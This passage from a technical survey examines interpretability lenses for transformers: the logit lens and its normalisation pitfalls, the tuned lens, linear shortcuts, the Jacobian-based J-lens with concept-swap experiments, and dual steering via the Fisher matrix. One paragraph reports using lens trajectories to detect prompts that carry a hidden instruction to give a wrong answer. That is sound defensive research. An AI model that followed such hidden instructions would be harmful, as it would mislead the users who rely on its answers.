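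Kongmanee (2025), in *An Attempt to Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers*, compares the lens with probing. A trained probe can reach high accuracy too easily when the vectors have many dimensions. The lens has no parameters to fit to the labels, so consistent success with it is more informative about how a layer stores the answer. But poor lens performance doesn't show that the answer is missing from the layer, since the layer may store it along directions that the output matrix doesn't map to that answer.

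### The final norm on earlier states

The lens includes the final norm because the output matrix was trained on normalised vectors. The length of h_l varies between layers, so without the norm, some layers' predictions would look more confident merely because their vectors are longer. However, researchers don't all apply the norm in the same way. The plots in *interpreting GPT* use vectors after normalisation but before the learned gain and bias. *LLM Microscope* (2025) defines the lens without the norm.

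Code for the logit lens can also apply the final norm twice by mistake. The revised version of *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) reports this mistake in its earlier code. The software had already normalised the last vector it returned, and the code then applied the final norm again. With RMSNorm, the second application multiplies each entry by its gain again.

These choices can change which word ranks first. Suppose h_l is (4, 2), the gains are 1 and 3, and words a and b have unembedding vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1).

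| Applied to h_l | Result | Log-odds of b over a |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (4, 2) | −2 |
| RMSNorm without gain | (1.26, 0.63) | −0.63 |
| Full RMSNorm | (1.26, 1.90) | 0.63 |
| Full RMSNorm, twice | (0.78, 3.53) | 2.75 |

The revision of *On the Tip of the Tongue* withdrew a classification of models and changed the conclusion about which layers matter. It also changed the prompts, so the double norm may not account for the whole difference.

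The final layer norm can distort an early layer even when it is applied in full and only once. It recomputes the mean and divisor for each h_l, but its gain and bias were fitted to h_L in training and stay fixed. For example, a gain of 3 may suit an entry that is usually small at the last layer, but the same entry may be large and serve another purpose at layer 5.

The bias in layer norm can reverse the ranking of two words, as it can at the last layer, when most of the vector's length lies in directions unrelated to either word, which may often be the case early in the network. Because the bias is the same in every context, it can also skew early readings towards the same words, whatever the text is about.

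A very large entry also distorts the reading, because it raises the divisor and so shrinks the rest of the vector. If later blocks remove the entry before the final norm, this shrinkage occurs in the lens but not at the model's final norm.

### Models that normalise after each block

A post-norm transformer normalises the residual stream after every addition. An intermediate vector therefore has several norms ahead of it, and the plain lens applies only the last. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) adapts the lens for such a model, the 15-layer network that chooses moves in the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. The network treats each of the 64 squares as a token.

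They set the outputs of all later attention steps and MLPs to zero but kept the later norms. Each norm recomputed its mean and standard deviation from the modified vector and applied its learned gain. They removed the norms' biases because later layers add those too. Keeping the biases changed the share of solved puzzles by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer.

The remaining steps are all linear except for the rescaling, and each norm cancels the rescaling done by the one before, so the whole chain amounts to one fixed matrix followed by a single division. This matrix can be far from the identity. For example, if ten norms remain and each has a gain of 1.2 on one entry and 1 on another, the first entry grows about sixfold relative to the second (ignoring the subtraction of the mean), and the plain lens would leave out this growth.

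The adapted lens made it possible to read chess moves from every layer. In a tournament between the layers, playing strength rose from an Elo rating of 351 for the input to 993 after the sixth layer, 1,117 after the twelfth and 2,268 for the full network. But through the middle layers, the ranking of moves had almost no correlation with the final ranking, so these layers were not simply producing rougher versions of the final answer.

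The correct move often appeared at an intermediate layer and then disappeared. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 puzzles where this happened. In 63.4 per cent of them, the correct move still ranked first after the last attention step, so the final MLP must have replaced it. Evidence beyond the lens comes from separate interventions on these positions, which showed that the network's representations of future moves affected its output.

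This success does not directly yield concept directions, because the part of the chess network that scores moves has its own nonlinear layers and combines pairs of squares. Unlike a token in a language model, a move therefore has no single output direction.

Some recent language models also have norms after their blocks, but these act on a block's output before it joins the stream. According to *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026), Gemma 2 adds these norms to the usual ones, while OLMo 2 uses them as a replacement. The stream itself remains unnormalised in both models, so the plain lens formula still applies. The paper also found that layers partly undo what the previous layer added. A lens reading taken between two such layers would include material that the next layer is about to remove.

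### Where the lens failed

Problems appeared as soon as researchers tried other models. In May 2021, nostalgebraist tested models with between 125 million and 2.7 billion parameters, including GPT-Neo, an open family modelled on GPT-3. The plain lens extracted nothing useful from GPT-Neo. A variant that keeps the last block helped:

norm(h_l + block_L(h_l))

This drops the assumption that the last block is the identity, but it feeds that block a vector from a much earlier layer than it normally receives. Belrose and colleagues found it only partly successful. On the abstract of "Attention Is All You Need", it gave no interpretable predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21.

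They found a different failure in BLOOM, a multilingual model, and in the smallest version of Meta's OPT. In more than half of the layers, the top token was often the input token instead of a plausible next word. This matters for measuring concepts because, if the current word is "queen", a high score for "queen" over "king" may reflect that input rather than the model's prediction.

Belrose and colleagues also tested whether the lens systematically favours certain tokens. They compared each token's average probability under the lens, over a large body of text, with its average probability in the model's final predictions. An unbiased lens would give the same averages. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the KL divergence between the two was 4 to 5 bits in most layers, even though the last block was kept. The lens therefore gave a token about 1/16 to 1/32 of the probability that the model gave it, as a geometric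 average weighted by the model's probabilities. For comparison, the divergence between Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters was 0.0068 bits, or a factor of about 1.005.

"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" argues that, because the logit lens is biased, its readings across layers can't be treated as a belief that the model updates on evidence. A rational agent should not be able to predict which way its own beliefs will move, but the bias makes the direction of change in the readings predictable.

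The lens can be biased and still use the right concept direction. Suppose the later blocks add the same vector c after every context. The numerator of the model's log-odds is then w_W · h_l + w_W · c, and the lens omits the second term. It therefore gets the threshold between "queen" and "king" wrong, but w_W is still the right direction for comparing contexts. Belrose and colleagues suggest that such a constant is part of the problem, since the outputs of later layers need not average zero.

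Their other measurement is more relevant to direction. For each layer of Pythia 12B, they computed the covariance matrix of the hidden states, which records how strongly the states vary along each direction and which entries vary together. They then compared layers using a similarity score that ignores the matrices' overall size. Two outlier dimensions that appear at layer 4 dominated the results. After they removed these, the matrices became steadily less similar as the layers got farther apart. The last layer's covariance often differed sharply from those just before it, which is evidence against treating every state as if it came from the last layer, as the logit lens does.

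This drift is still indirect evidence. If a block writes a lot of new information about punctuation, the covariance changes, but the direction for male→female may stay the same. Conversely, two concepts with equal variance could swap directions without changing the covariance.

Other results from the same study suggest that neighbouring layers have much in common. When Belrose and colleagues replaced a single layer of the 32-layer Pythia 6.9B with the identity, the loss rose only slightly, except for the first layer, which was crucial. They also compared each layer's output with the gradient of the loss, the direction that raises the loss fastest. The cosine was negative at least 95 per cent of the time at every layer, as expected if each layer improves the prediction a little. Its magnitude never exceeded 0.05, although this is far more than chance would produce in a space with over eight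 million dimensions (all positions together). Most of each layer's output therefore does not immediately improve the prediction. The lens at layer 16 also removes 16 layers at once, so the small effect of removing one layer is not enough to justify it.

### Tests on newer models

*LogitLens4LLMs* (2025) provides software for applying the lens to newer architectures, because earlier tools mainly covered GPT-2 and the first Llama models. Most evidence about how well the lens works on the newer architectures comes from studies that use it to investigate something else.

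*Senses Wide Shut* (2026) applied the plain lens, with the final RMSNorm, to models that process text, images and sound. In Qwen2.5-Omni and two others, the correct answer was readable at intermediate layers on ordinary questions, but much less so on misleading ones. In Baichuan-Omni-1.5, MiniCPM-o 2.6 and OmniVinci, the lens showed almost no signal at any layer, but linear probes recovered the signal from misleading questions with 83 to 99 per cent accuracy. Because the lens can miss information that is present, the paper bases its claims about what the models represent on the probes instead.

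In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) compared the lens with probes on counting how often a letter occurs in a word, a task language models do badly. They tested Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Most models did little better than chance when the possible answers were one, two or three. Yet linear probes at the word's last token recovered the right count with over 80 per cent accuracy at most layers.

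Datta and colleagues used the lens to track the gap between the probabilities of the model's wrong answer and the correct one at the position where the model predicts the answer. This gap grew in the last layers. In Qwen2.5-3B, which nearly always answers "1", the final layer raised the probability of that answer by about 30 percentage points. The corresponding increase in Llama-3.2-3B was 7 points. Datta and colleagues conclude that late layers suppress an answer that the model has already computed.

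The lens results alone don't establish this. The analysis included only prompts that the model got wrong, so the gap had to be positive at the last layer. If an earlier layer isn't yet aligned with the output directions for digits, the lens gives every count a probability near zero, and the gap is near zero too. The gap would then grow as the wrong answer emerged, even if no layer had favoured the right one. The probes don't establish it either, because their accuracy was highest at the word itself and dropped below 80 per cent at the prediction position in Qwen2.5-3B, the model for which the researchers compared positions. Activation patching gives some independent support, because copying in the activity of one last-layer attention head from a prompt with the right answer made performance worse.

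The lens in this study also normalises intermediate vectors with the norm of the layer they come from rather than the final norm. This avoids a mismatch between the norm and the state, but the output matrix then receives vectors with a different gain from the one it was trained with.

### A borrowed geometry

The lens gives every layer the same probe direction w_W for a concept. One can also use, at earlier layers, the last layer's steering direction v_W / g or the angles that the causal inner product assigns to pairs of concepts. None of these depends on h_l or on what layer l has learned. They describe the geometry of the output, which may or may not also be the geometry of layer l.

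The Jacobian makes the condition precise. For small changes at h_l, the true probe direction is the pulled-back one, J_lᵀ u_W. The lens uses only the derivative of the norm, so its own local direction is J_norm(h_l)ᵀ u_W, which is w_W with its component along h_l removed, up to length. The borrowed direction is right when

J_lᵀ u_W ≈ a J_norm(h_l)ᵀ u_W, with a > 0

This condition is weaker than requiring the later blocks to be the identity. If a later block doubles the component along w_W, the lens underestimates the strength of the concept but still has the right direction. Adding a constant also leaves the direction right, as long as it doesn't change the derivatives. A block that reads the concept from some other direction violates the condition, as the neuron in the example did for y above 1.

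The condition must also hold in every context of interest, because w_W is fixed. This seems unlikely in early layers, where Shafran and Geva found that the best local direction for a concept varies a lot between contexts.

A lens reading that agrees with the final prediction doesn't establish the condition at later layers either. At (1, 3) in the example, the lens and the model both favour "queen", but the lens direction is (1, 0) and the pulled-back probe is (1, 2). Finding the difference requires running the later blocks, either to compute their derivatives or to see what happens when h_l changes.

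## Lenses that correct for the layers in between

The logit lens treats every block after layer l as the identity. Later methods put a matrix in place of the identity, and some also add a constant:

λ ≈ norm(M_l h_l + b_l)

The output matrix then turns this vector into scores as usual. If M_l is the identity and b_l is zero, this is the plain logit lens. Each method uses the same M_l and b_l in every context, so these methods differ only in how they set M_l and b_l.

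A network with two dimensions and no final norm illustrates how the right matrix can correct for later layers. Suppose one block remains after layer l, and it moves whatever lies on the first axis to the second. It adds (−x, x) to h_l = (x, y), so the last vector is (0, x + y). For a token with unembedding vector (0, 1), the plain lens gives a logit of 0 at h_l = (2, 0), while the model gives 2.

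The block's matrix has rows (0, 0) and (1, 1). It turns (2, 0) into (0, 2), so the corrected lens gives the right logit, 2. We can get the same logit by leaving h_l as it is and mapping the token's vector back to layer l. Multiplying (0, 1) by the transpose of the matrix gives (1, 1), whose dot product with (2, 0) is also 2. The token's direction at layer l is therefore (1, 1), whereas the plain lens uses (0, 1).

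This block is linear, so one matrix describes it exactly. Real blocks are nonlinear, and any single matrix is a compromise between contexts.

### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues built the tuned lens in two steps. They first replaced the zero that the logit lens substitutes for the later blocks' output with a learned constant, b_l. They then added a learned matrix, A_l, to correct for the drift in coordinates between layers. For each layer, they trained the pair to minimise

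KL( P(· | x) ‖ P_l(· | x) )

averaged over contexts, where P is the model's final prediction and P_l is the lens's. The target is the model's own prediction and not the word that actually comes next in the text. The lens therefore gains nothing by learning facts about language that the model doesn't know.

The output matrix stays fixed. A separate output matrix for each layer would have one row per vocabulary token, and the team found that learning one took many more steps and often gave worse predictions. Each A_l has only d rows and starts as the identity. Training takes 250 steps of 2¹⁸ tokens each, about 66 million in total, and a machine with eight GPUs can train the lenses for all of a model's layers in under an hour.

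The tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens in every model family tested and was much less biased towards particular tokens. It also worked on GPT-Neo and BLOOM, where the logit lens had failed. In *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026) trained tuned lenses for eight newer models, from the Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They measured how often each lens ranked the model's final choice first. In roughly the first fifth of the layers, the logit lens did so at about 1 per cent of positions and the tuned lens at 20 to 35 per cent. In the middle layers, the logit lens was at 3 to 10 per cent, while the tuned lens rose to about 56 per cent. The logit lens reached 30 to 50 per cent only in the last fifth.

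Belrose and colleagues also used the lenses to detect prompts with a hidden instruction to give a wrong answer. They recorded how Pythia 12B's prediction changed from layer to layer and ran a standard outlier detector on this record. On QNLI, a set of questions about short passages, the detector scored 1.00 with the tuned lens and 0.68 with the logit lens, where guessing scores 0.5. But a simpler method that uses only the middle layer's vectors did about as well on most tasks.

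For a concept such as male→female, the tuned lens gives each layer its own probe direction. In a model with RMSNorm, it favours "queen" over "king" when

w_W · (A_l h_l + b_l) = (A_lᵀ w_W) · h_l + w_W · b_l

is positive. The matrix thus changes the direction from w_W to A_lᵀ w_W, and the constant moves the threshold. These directions probably change gradually with depth, because a map fitted to one layer usually works on nearby layers with only a small rise in loss. The rise was largest between layers whose hidden states had the least similar covariances (a rank correlation of −0.78).

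### Linear shortcuts

At about the same time, Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues proposed a related method in *Jump to Conclusions*, which fits linear shortcuts from one layer to another. A shortcut to the last layer comes from ordinary regression, which finds the matrix that minimises the average of

‖h_L − M_l h_l‖²

over a sample of texts. This has an exact solution, M_l = E[h_L h_lᵀ] E[h_l h_lᵀ]^(−1), provided the second matrix is invertible.

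The regression and the tuned lens penalize errors differently. If the map misses h_L by 10 along a direction orthogonal to every token's unembedding vector, the squared error rises by 100, but the tuned lens's loss changes only through the final norm's divisor. A small error along the difference between two likely tokens' unembedding vectors barely raises the squared error, although it may change which token ranks first. The regression is therefore better for reconstructing the whole vector, and the tuned lens for recovering the prediction.

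### The J-lens

Both of these maps depend on what tends to occur together in text. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, use derivatives instead. Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, starts from the effect that a small change to h_l at position t has on the last layer's vector at position t′, which is either the same position or a later one. They average the Jacobians over both positions and over 1,000 prompts that resemble pretraining text:

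J̄_l = E[ ∂h_(L,t′) / ∂h_(l,t) ]

The bar distinguishes this average from J_l, which is specific to a single context and includes the final norm. The lens multiplies h_l by J̄_l, then applies the final norm and the output matrix, with no added constant. The researchers call the product of the transpose of J̄_l and a token's unembedding vector the token's J-lens vector. In the two-dimensional example, J̄_l is the matrix with rows (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the token's J-lens vector is (1, 1).

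Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) report in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* that fitting the lens takes one forward pass and d backward passes per prompt. They note that the published code sums the effects on later positions, whereas the formula averages them. The code also skips the first 16 positions of each prompt, whose vectors are atypical.

A lens that averages Jacobians across contexts can show a concept itself, while a Jacobian from a single prompt would mix the concept with its use in that prompt. For example, to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to work out that the animal is a spider. In this context, a vector for "spider" should mostly affect the output by making "8" more likely. The same vector has other effects in other contexts, but its most consistent effect is to make the model more likely to write "spider", either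 immediately or later.

Gurnee and colleagues found "spider" in the J-lens output at intermediate layers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens ranked 21 first about 71 per cent of the way through the network and 42 first at about 79 per cent. The answer, 49, ranked first only in the final layers. Separate patching experiments showed that the model used these quantities at the same depths.

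The J-lens and the logit lens agree closely in the last several layers. The J-lens also gives meaningful words in some earlier layers where the logit lens does not, though its output is mostly noise too in roughly the first third of the network. The researchers still found the logit lens useful and say it captures much of the same structure, but less reliably. The forum post *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* calls the J-lens a straightforward upgrade to the logit lens, but adds that it helps find the variables in a model and reveals little about how the model computes them.

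### Swapping one concept for another

To test whether the J-lens vectors affect the model's reasoning, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged one for another. Given the vectors for "spider" and "ant", they write h_l as

h_l = c₁ v_spider + c₂ v_ant + rest

where the rest is orthogonal to both vectors. They swap c₁ and c₂, leave the rest unchanged, and let the model continue. Doing this at every token position changed Sonnet 4.5's answer about the web-spinning animal from 8 to 6.

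The team repeated this on 50 prompts with an unspoken intermediate step. The answer that fitted the new concept ranked first in 54 per cent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70 per cent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answers, by a median of about 17 per cent of the depth. The model therefore seems to use the intermediate concept before it has computed the answer. This counts against the explanation that the swap works because the vector for "ant" already contains a little of the answer "6".

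A second experiment used probes found without the lens. To make the probe for each intermediate concept, the researchers averaged the activations over prompts that implied it and subtracted the average over all the concepts. They then split the probe into a combination of at most 25 J-lens vectors and a remainder. The J-lens part accounted for 10 to 15 per cent of the probe's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61 per cent of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder did so in 28 per cent, and in only 6 per cent when the researchers held the concept's J-lens components at their original values. So most of what this kind of probe measures has little direct effect on the answer.

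A single swap can also change the answers to several questions. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. In a larger test with countries, months, animals and number words, swaps gave the expected answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swaps. Swaps worked least well for number words, possibly because the model handles small numbers elsewhere or because its directions for them don't match the J-lens vectors.

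Some uses of a concept did not depend on these vectors. The researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced the vector for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. A layer can thus hold information about one concept in several directions, and different tasks can use different directions.

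These experiments go beyond the definition of the lens, since a derivative describes only small changes and a swap is a large one. But the success rates measure only how often the expected answer came first, not off-target changes. The swap also steers with carried-back probe directions, which again means choosing the ordinary dot product.

### What can be predicted and what the model uses

Gurnee and colleagues object that the tuned lens is correlational. It is trained to predict the final output from h_l, so it may rely on features that the model itself does not use.

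Suppose the model's log-odds between two words equal x, the first entry of h_l, and the second entry, y, equals x in all the training texts. Lenses that compute the log-odds as x, y or (x + y)/2 all fit perfectly. If training produces the (x + y)/2 lens, adding 1 to y raises the lens's log-odds by 0.5 but doesn't change the model's. The derivative of the model's log-odds with respect to (x, y) is (1, 0), however x and y are correlated.

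On prompts with an unspoken intermediate step, the researchers found that the tuned lens tends to "skip ahead" to the answer. Its training makes this unsurprising. If a vector contains "spider" and the question asks for a number of legs, "8" is a good guess at the final output, so the lens can learn to give "8" before the model has computed it. They consider the tuned lens less useful than even the logit lens for studying such steps.

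Belrose and colleagues had anticipated part of this criticism. They searched for the directions whose erasure changed the tuned lens's output most, then erased the same directions in the model. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the two effects had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but little effect on the model. This is good evidence that the lens did not rely on features that the model doesn't use. But it doesn't rule out skipping ahead. Erasing "spider" would change both the lens's "8" and the model's final answer, so the direction would pass the test even if the lens produced "8" before the model had computed it.

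In another test, on Pythia 160M, they replaced the most influential directions with values from other texts and compared how the lens's and the model's predictions shifted. The shifts agreed better in later layers, and at every layer they agreed somewhat better for the tuned lens than for the logit lens. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) says that neither older lens has been much use for interventions, whereas J-lens vectors are suited to interventions.

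The objection matters less if the aim is to find how early the final prediction can be recovered. It is serious for steering, because a direction that merely occurs alongside the concept in text will not change the output.

### The limits of one averaged Jacobian

The J-lens has the opposite weakness. It averages Jacobians that each describe a real effect in one context, but the average may not describe any context well. In the earlier example with a ReLU neuron, the pulled-back probe direction is (1, 0) when the neuron is off and (1, 2) when it is on. If the neuron is on in half of the contexts, the average direction is (1, 1), which matches neither case.

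| h_l | Logit lens | Averaged Jacobian | Actual log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 3) | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| (0, 3) | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| (−1, 2) | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The average does much better than the logit lens in the middle rows. But in the last row it shows a preference that the model doesn't have, and (1, 1) is not the best local direction in any context.

Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, work out which directions survive the averaging. For a direction v of length 1, they write the length of its averaged effect as a product:

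‖J̄_l v‖ = a(v) · ρ_τ(v) · ρ_c(v)

The first factor, a(v), is the average size of the effect in single contexts and at single later positions. The other two factors, each between 0 and 1, give the share of the effect that remains after averaging over later positions and then over contexts. For example, if a direction always has an effect of size 10, but the effect points one way in half of the contexts and the opposite way in the other half, the average is zero and the lens cannot detect the direction. If a direction has the same effect of size 1 in every context and at every later position, averaging does not reduce it.

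The J-lens therefore favours information that works the same way in every context and persists over many words, such as the topic of a document. It tends to miss information that changes from word to word, such as parts of speech, and directions whose meaning depends on an instruction like "today is opposite day". In four open models, Ostrow and colleagues plotted the singular values of individual Jacobians and of their mean, and the mean's values did not resemble those of a typical individual Jacobian. They also checked their theory on a small transformer that predicted sequences from a known random process, in which they could control how steady each piece of information was.

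This may explain the noise in early layers, where Shafran and Geva found that a concept's best local direction differs greatly between contexts. Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether the J-lens fails in these layers or the layers lack the kind of content it detects.

Stein's lemma also connects the averaged Jacobian to the regression shortcut. If h_l followed a normal distribution and the output depended on h_l alone, the average Jacobian would equal the slope matrix of the best linear regression (with a constant). Ostrow and colleagues criticise an earlier analysis for relying on this equality, because hidden states have a few extremely large entries and are far from normal. The two can differ for the neuron above, which contributes 2 max(0, y − 1). If y were 0 in half of the contexts and 4 in the rest, the average derivative of this contribution with respect to y would be 1, while the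 regression slope would be 1.5.

The analysis they criticise comes from *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026), which also found that a few pairs of positions account for most of the Jacobian's magnitude. Filtering the average on this basis improved the lens's readings of intermediate concepts.

### The J++-lens

The J++-lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey proposed in 2026, also filters the average. As Petrowitsch and colleagues describe it, the method first sorts each layer's activations into eight clusters of similar vectors and averages the Jacobians within each cluster. It then combines the eight matrices:

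J_l⁺⁺ = w₁ J̄_(l,1) + … + w₈ J̄_(l,8)

The method sets the weights so that the lens shows the unstated intermediate step in a set of test questions. For example, when the question is how many chambers there are in the organ that pumps blood, the lens should show "heart". Clusters with incoherent readings get small or negative weights.

The method also replaces the ordinary backward pass with layer-wise relevance propagation, a set of rules for tracing an output back to its causes. This stops noise from building up through the norms and MLPs. Petrowitsch and colleagues report that the resulting lens gives better readings than the J-lens.

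After these changes, the matrix is no longer an average of the model's derivatives. It also depends on labelled questions, so success on similar questions is partly a result of the fitting. The clusters disappear once the weights are fixed. In the neuron example, one cluster could contain the contexts where the neuron is on and another the contexts where it is off. The J++-lens would then combine (1, 0) and (1, 2) in a better proportion, but each layer would still have only one direction for the concept.

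All these lenses also describe concepts through single tokens, as the output matrix does, although Gurnee and colleagues mention extensions to longer phrases.

### Three phases across depth

Lombardo and colleagues use their tuned lenses to study how the required correction changes from layer to layer. They write each lens's matrix as the identity plus a correction, I + C_l, and take the input directions that C_l changes most, usually the top 5 to 15 per cent. They then compare neighbouring layers by the average cosine of the angles between the subspaces these directions span.

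In all eight models, this similarity rose in the early layers, stayed nearly level for a long stretch and fell towards the end. The researchers divide the network accordingly:

| Phase | Average share of depth | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Seeding Multiplexing | 20% | Hidden states spread over more directions; the final token is often among the top candidates |
| Hoisting Overriding | 59% | The spread stays stable; one candidate gradually pulls ahead |
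| Focal Convergence | 21% | Large updates along few directions make the answer readable by the logit lens |

Deeper models mainly have a longer second phase. Each additional layer lengthened it by about 0.89 layers in the Qwen2.5 family and by about 0.62 in OLMo 2, while the third phase hardly grew. Updates to the residual stream became up to ten times as large in the third phase, which fits the plain lens's improvement in late layers.

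The researchers found three phases partly because they looked for one breakpoint in each half of the curve, which splits almost any curve into three parts. They justify this choice by showing that single-peaked functions fit the data well. But smooth curves do not require sharp boundaries, and the phases may be convenient names for a gradual change.

The analysis also describes only the correction, not the complete readout. In the two-dimensional example, the correction has rows (−1, 0) and (1, 0), so it changes only the first axis. The method would therefore find the direction (1, 0), while the token's direction at layer l is (1, 1). It would miss the second axis, which matters equally for the prediction, because that axis needs no correction.

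Lombardo and colleagues conclude from the high scores in the first layers that candidates for the next token are already present there, hidden in overlapping directions. But the correlational objection applies here too, because a trained map could do fairly well at layer 1 just by learning which word usually follows the current one. The researchers acknowledge that their interpretation of the phases rests on correlations and needs testing with interventions.

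Gurnee and colleagues also found three blocks of layers when they compared the relations among J-lens vectors at different depths. In Sonnet 4.5, the middle block runs from about 38 to 92 per cent of the depth, so it starts and ends later than the average second phase. Although the two studies measured different things in different models, in both the geometry changes relatively little over a long middle stretch and differs near the input and the output.

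### What one good map per layer would imply

Suppose that, for some layer l, a single matrix and constant gave

h_L = M_l h_l + b_l + e

with an error e that stayed small in every context of interest. Much of the last-layer theory could then be carried back to layer l. In a model with RMSNorm, the log-odds of a counterfactual pair would be

α [ (M_lᵀ w_W) · h_l + w_W · b_l + w_W · e ] / RMS(h_L)

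Every token would have a direction at layer l, equal to M_lᵀ times its gain-adjusted unembedding vector. Word pairs that share a direction at the output would also share one at layer l. The last term shows how far this holds for a particular concept. Large errors in directions unrelated to male→female can harm that concept's probe only through the divisor.

For steering, we need a vector v such that M_l v equals the steering direction at h_L. If M_l is invertible, there is exactly one. The matrix in the two-dimensional example is not invertible, since it maps both (1, 0) and (0, 1) to (0, 1), and (1, −1) to zero. Either axis would steer the token equally well, and no vector at layer l could produce a change along the first axis of h_L. When several vectors have the same effect, choosing between them requires an inner product.

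Current maps are far from exact. Even near the end of the second phase, the tuned lenses of Lombardo and colleagues missed the model's top prediction at more than 40 per cent of positions. Accuracy on ordinary text is also the wrong measure for steering, which needs M_l v to match the change that adding v causes. The lens that read half of x and half of y had no error on any training text, but it would wrongly predict an effect from adding a vector along y.

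## Measuring an intermediate direction by its effect on the prediction

A steering vector should change one concept without changing the rest of the prediction. This suggests measuring the size of a change by how far it moves the prediction, regardless of its length in the residual stream. Park and colleagues developed this idea for λ in their study of the geometry of softmax, and Wang and colleagues extended the result to intermediate layers.

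### Distance at the output

Suppose we add a small vector δ to λ. The log-probability of token y is λ · γ(y) − A(λ), so averaging its change over the original prediction gives the KL divergence between the two predictions:

KL(P_λ ‖ P_(λ+δ)) = A(λ + δ) − A(λ) − δ · E[γ]

where E[γ] is the average unembedding vector, which weights each token by its current probability. This average is also the gradient of A, so the first-order terms cancel. To second order,

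KL ≈ ½ δᵀHδ, with H = E[(γ − E[γ])(γ − E[γ])ᵀ]

H is the Fisher matrix, the covariance of the unembedding vectors under the current prediction. δᵀHδ is the variance of the logit changes δ · γ(y) across tokens, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. It is therefore close to zero when δ raises the logits of all likely tokens by the same amount, and larger when δ raises some and lowers others.

This measure stays the same when we change the coordinates of λ and γ together, as in the argument that training does not fix the angles. Here the predictions determine the angles, without the extra principle that the causal inner product needed.

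The causal inner product also uses the inverse of a covariance matrix of unembedding vectors, but weights all tokens in the vocabulary equally. This uniform covariance is fixed for the whole model, while H depends on the context. The two matrices are equal only when the model assigns all tokens the same probability. In the four-word model with "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine", both matrices give the same steering directions in every context, because sex and language are always independent in its predictions. The directions can differ if the vocabulary also includes words without a counterpart.

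### Why a probe direction cannot simply be added

The average unembedding vector E[γ] gives each λ a second set of coordinates, φ(λ), which Park and colleagues call dual coordinates. A straight line in one set is usually curved in the other. Their example uses an image model and the captions "a black dog" and "a white dog". Halfway between the two captions' values of λ, pictures of a black-and-white dog become much more likely than under either caption. The model instead mixes the two original predictions halfway between the values of φ, so black dogs and white dogs both remain likely.

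A probe direction u_W changes with the coordinates in the same way as φ, so the result of adding it to λ depends on the arbitrary choice of coordinates. Dual steering adds it to φ:

φ(λ_t) = φ(λ_0) + t u_W

A small step Δλ changes φ by about H Δλ. To follow this path, we can therefore take small steps that solve

H Δλ = ε u_W

so each step points along H⁻¹u_W, and H has to be recomputed along the way.

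A made-up vocabulary of three words shows the difference. In it, "father" is (0, 0), "mother" is (1, 0) and "friend" is (1, 1), with probabilities of 50, 25 and 25 per cent. We want "mother" to be nine times as likely as "father", without changing the probability of "friend".

| Method | Direction in λ | father | mother | friend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | 50.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| Adding the probe direction | (1, 0) | 5.3% | 47.4% | 47.4% |
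| Causal inner product | (2, −1) | 8.2% | 74.2% | 17.5% |
| Dual steering | turns from (3, −2) to (10, −1) | 7.5% | 67.5% | 25.0% |

Adding the probe direction raises the logit of "friend" as much as that of "mother". The causal inner product corrects for this with a fixed vector, which here lowers the probability of "friend" too much. Dual steering has to change direction as it proceeds, because the right correction depends on how likely "mother" has become. By this measure, a concept with a single probe direction has no single best steering direction, even in the last layer.

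### The theorem and its assumptions

Park and colleagues prove that dual steering finds the λ whose prediction is closest to the original in KL divergence among all λ with a given probe reading, provided a closest one exists. The gradient of this divergence with respect to λ is φ(λ) − φ(λ_0). At the minimum, this gradient has no component along the hyperplane of vectors with the required reading, so it is parallel to u_W.

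A second part of the theorem concerns off-target change and needs two assumptions. The probe reading must determine the probability of the concept exactly, wherever λ lies. The prediction must also be concept-factorizable, which means that every counterfactual pair has the same odds. If "mother" is three times as likely as "father", for example, "aunt" must be three times as likely as "uncle". The total divergence then splits into two parts:

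KL_total = m KL_concept + KL_off-target

where m is the initial probability of all the pairs together. The first part is the same for every λ with the required probe reading, so minimising the total also minimises the off-target part.

The equation for Δλ may have no solution. If the model gives probability only to "father" and "uncle", the covariance H contains no variation from male to female. φ is an average of unembedding vectors, so it cannot leave the region they span. Park and colleagues therefore replace H with H + αI, where α is 0.005. When the prediction is too concentrated, the added term first spreads it over more words, until H contains enough variation for the concept to change.

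### Dual steering in Gemma-3-4B

To test dual steering on Gemma-3-4B, the researchers collected λ from 10,000 web texts and kept the positions where the three most likely next tokens all belonged to one side of a concept and had a combined probability of at least 70 per cent. The concepts were the change from a verb's base form to its third-person, "-ing" or past form, and the change from English to French. Their probes were differences between average representations, computed in either λ or φ.

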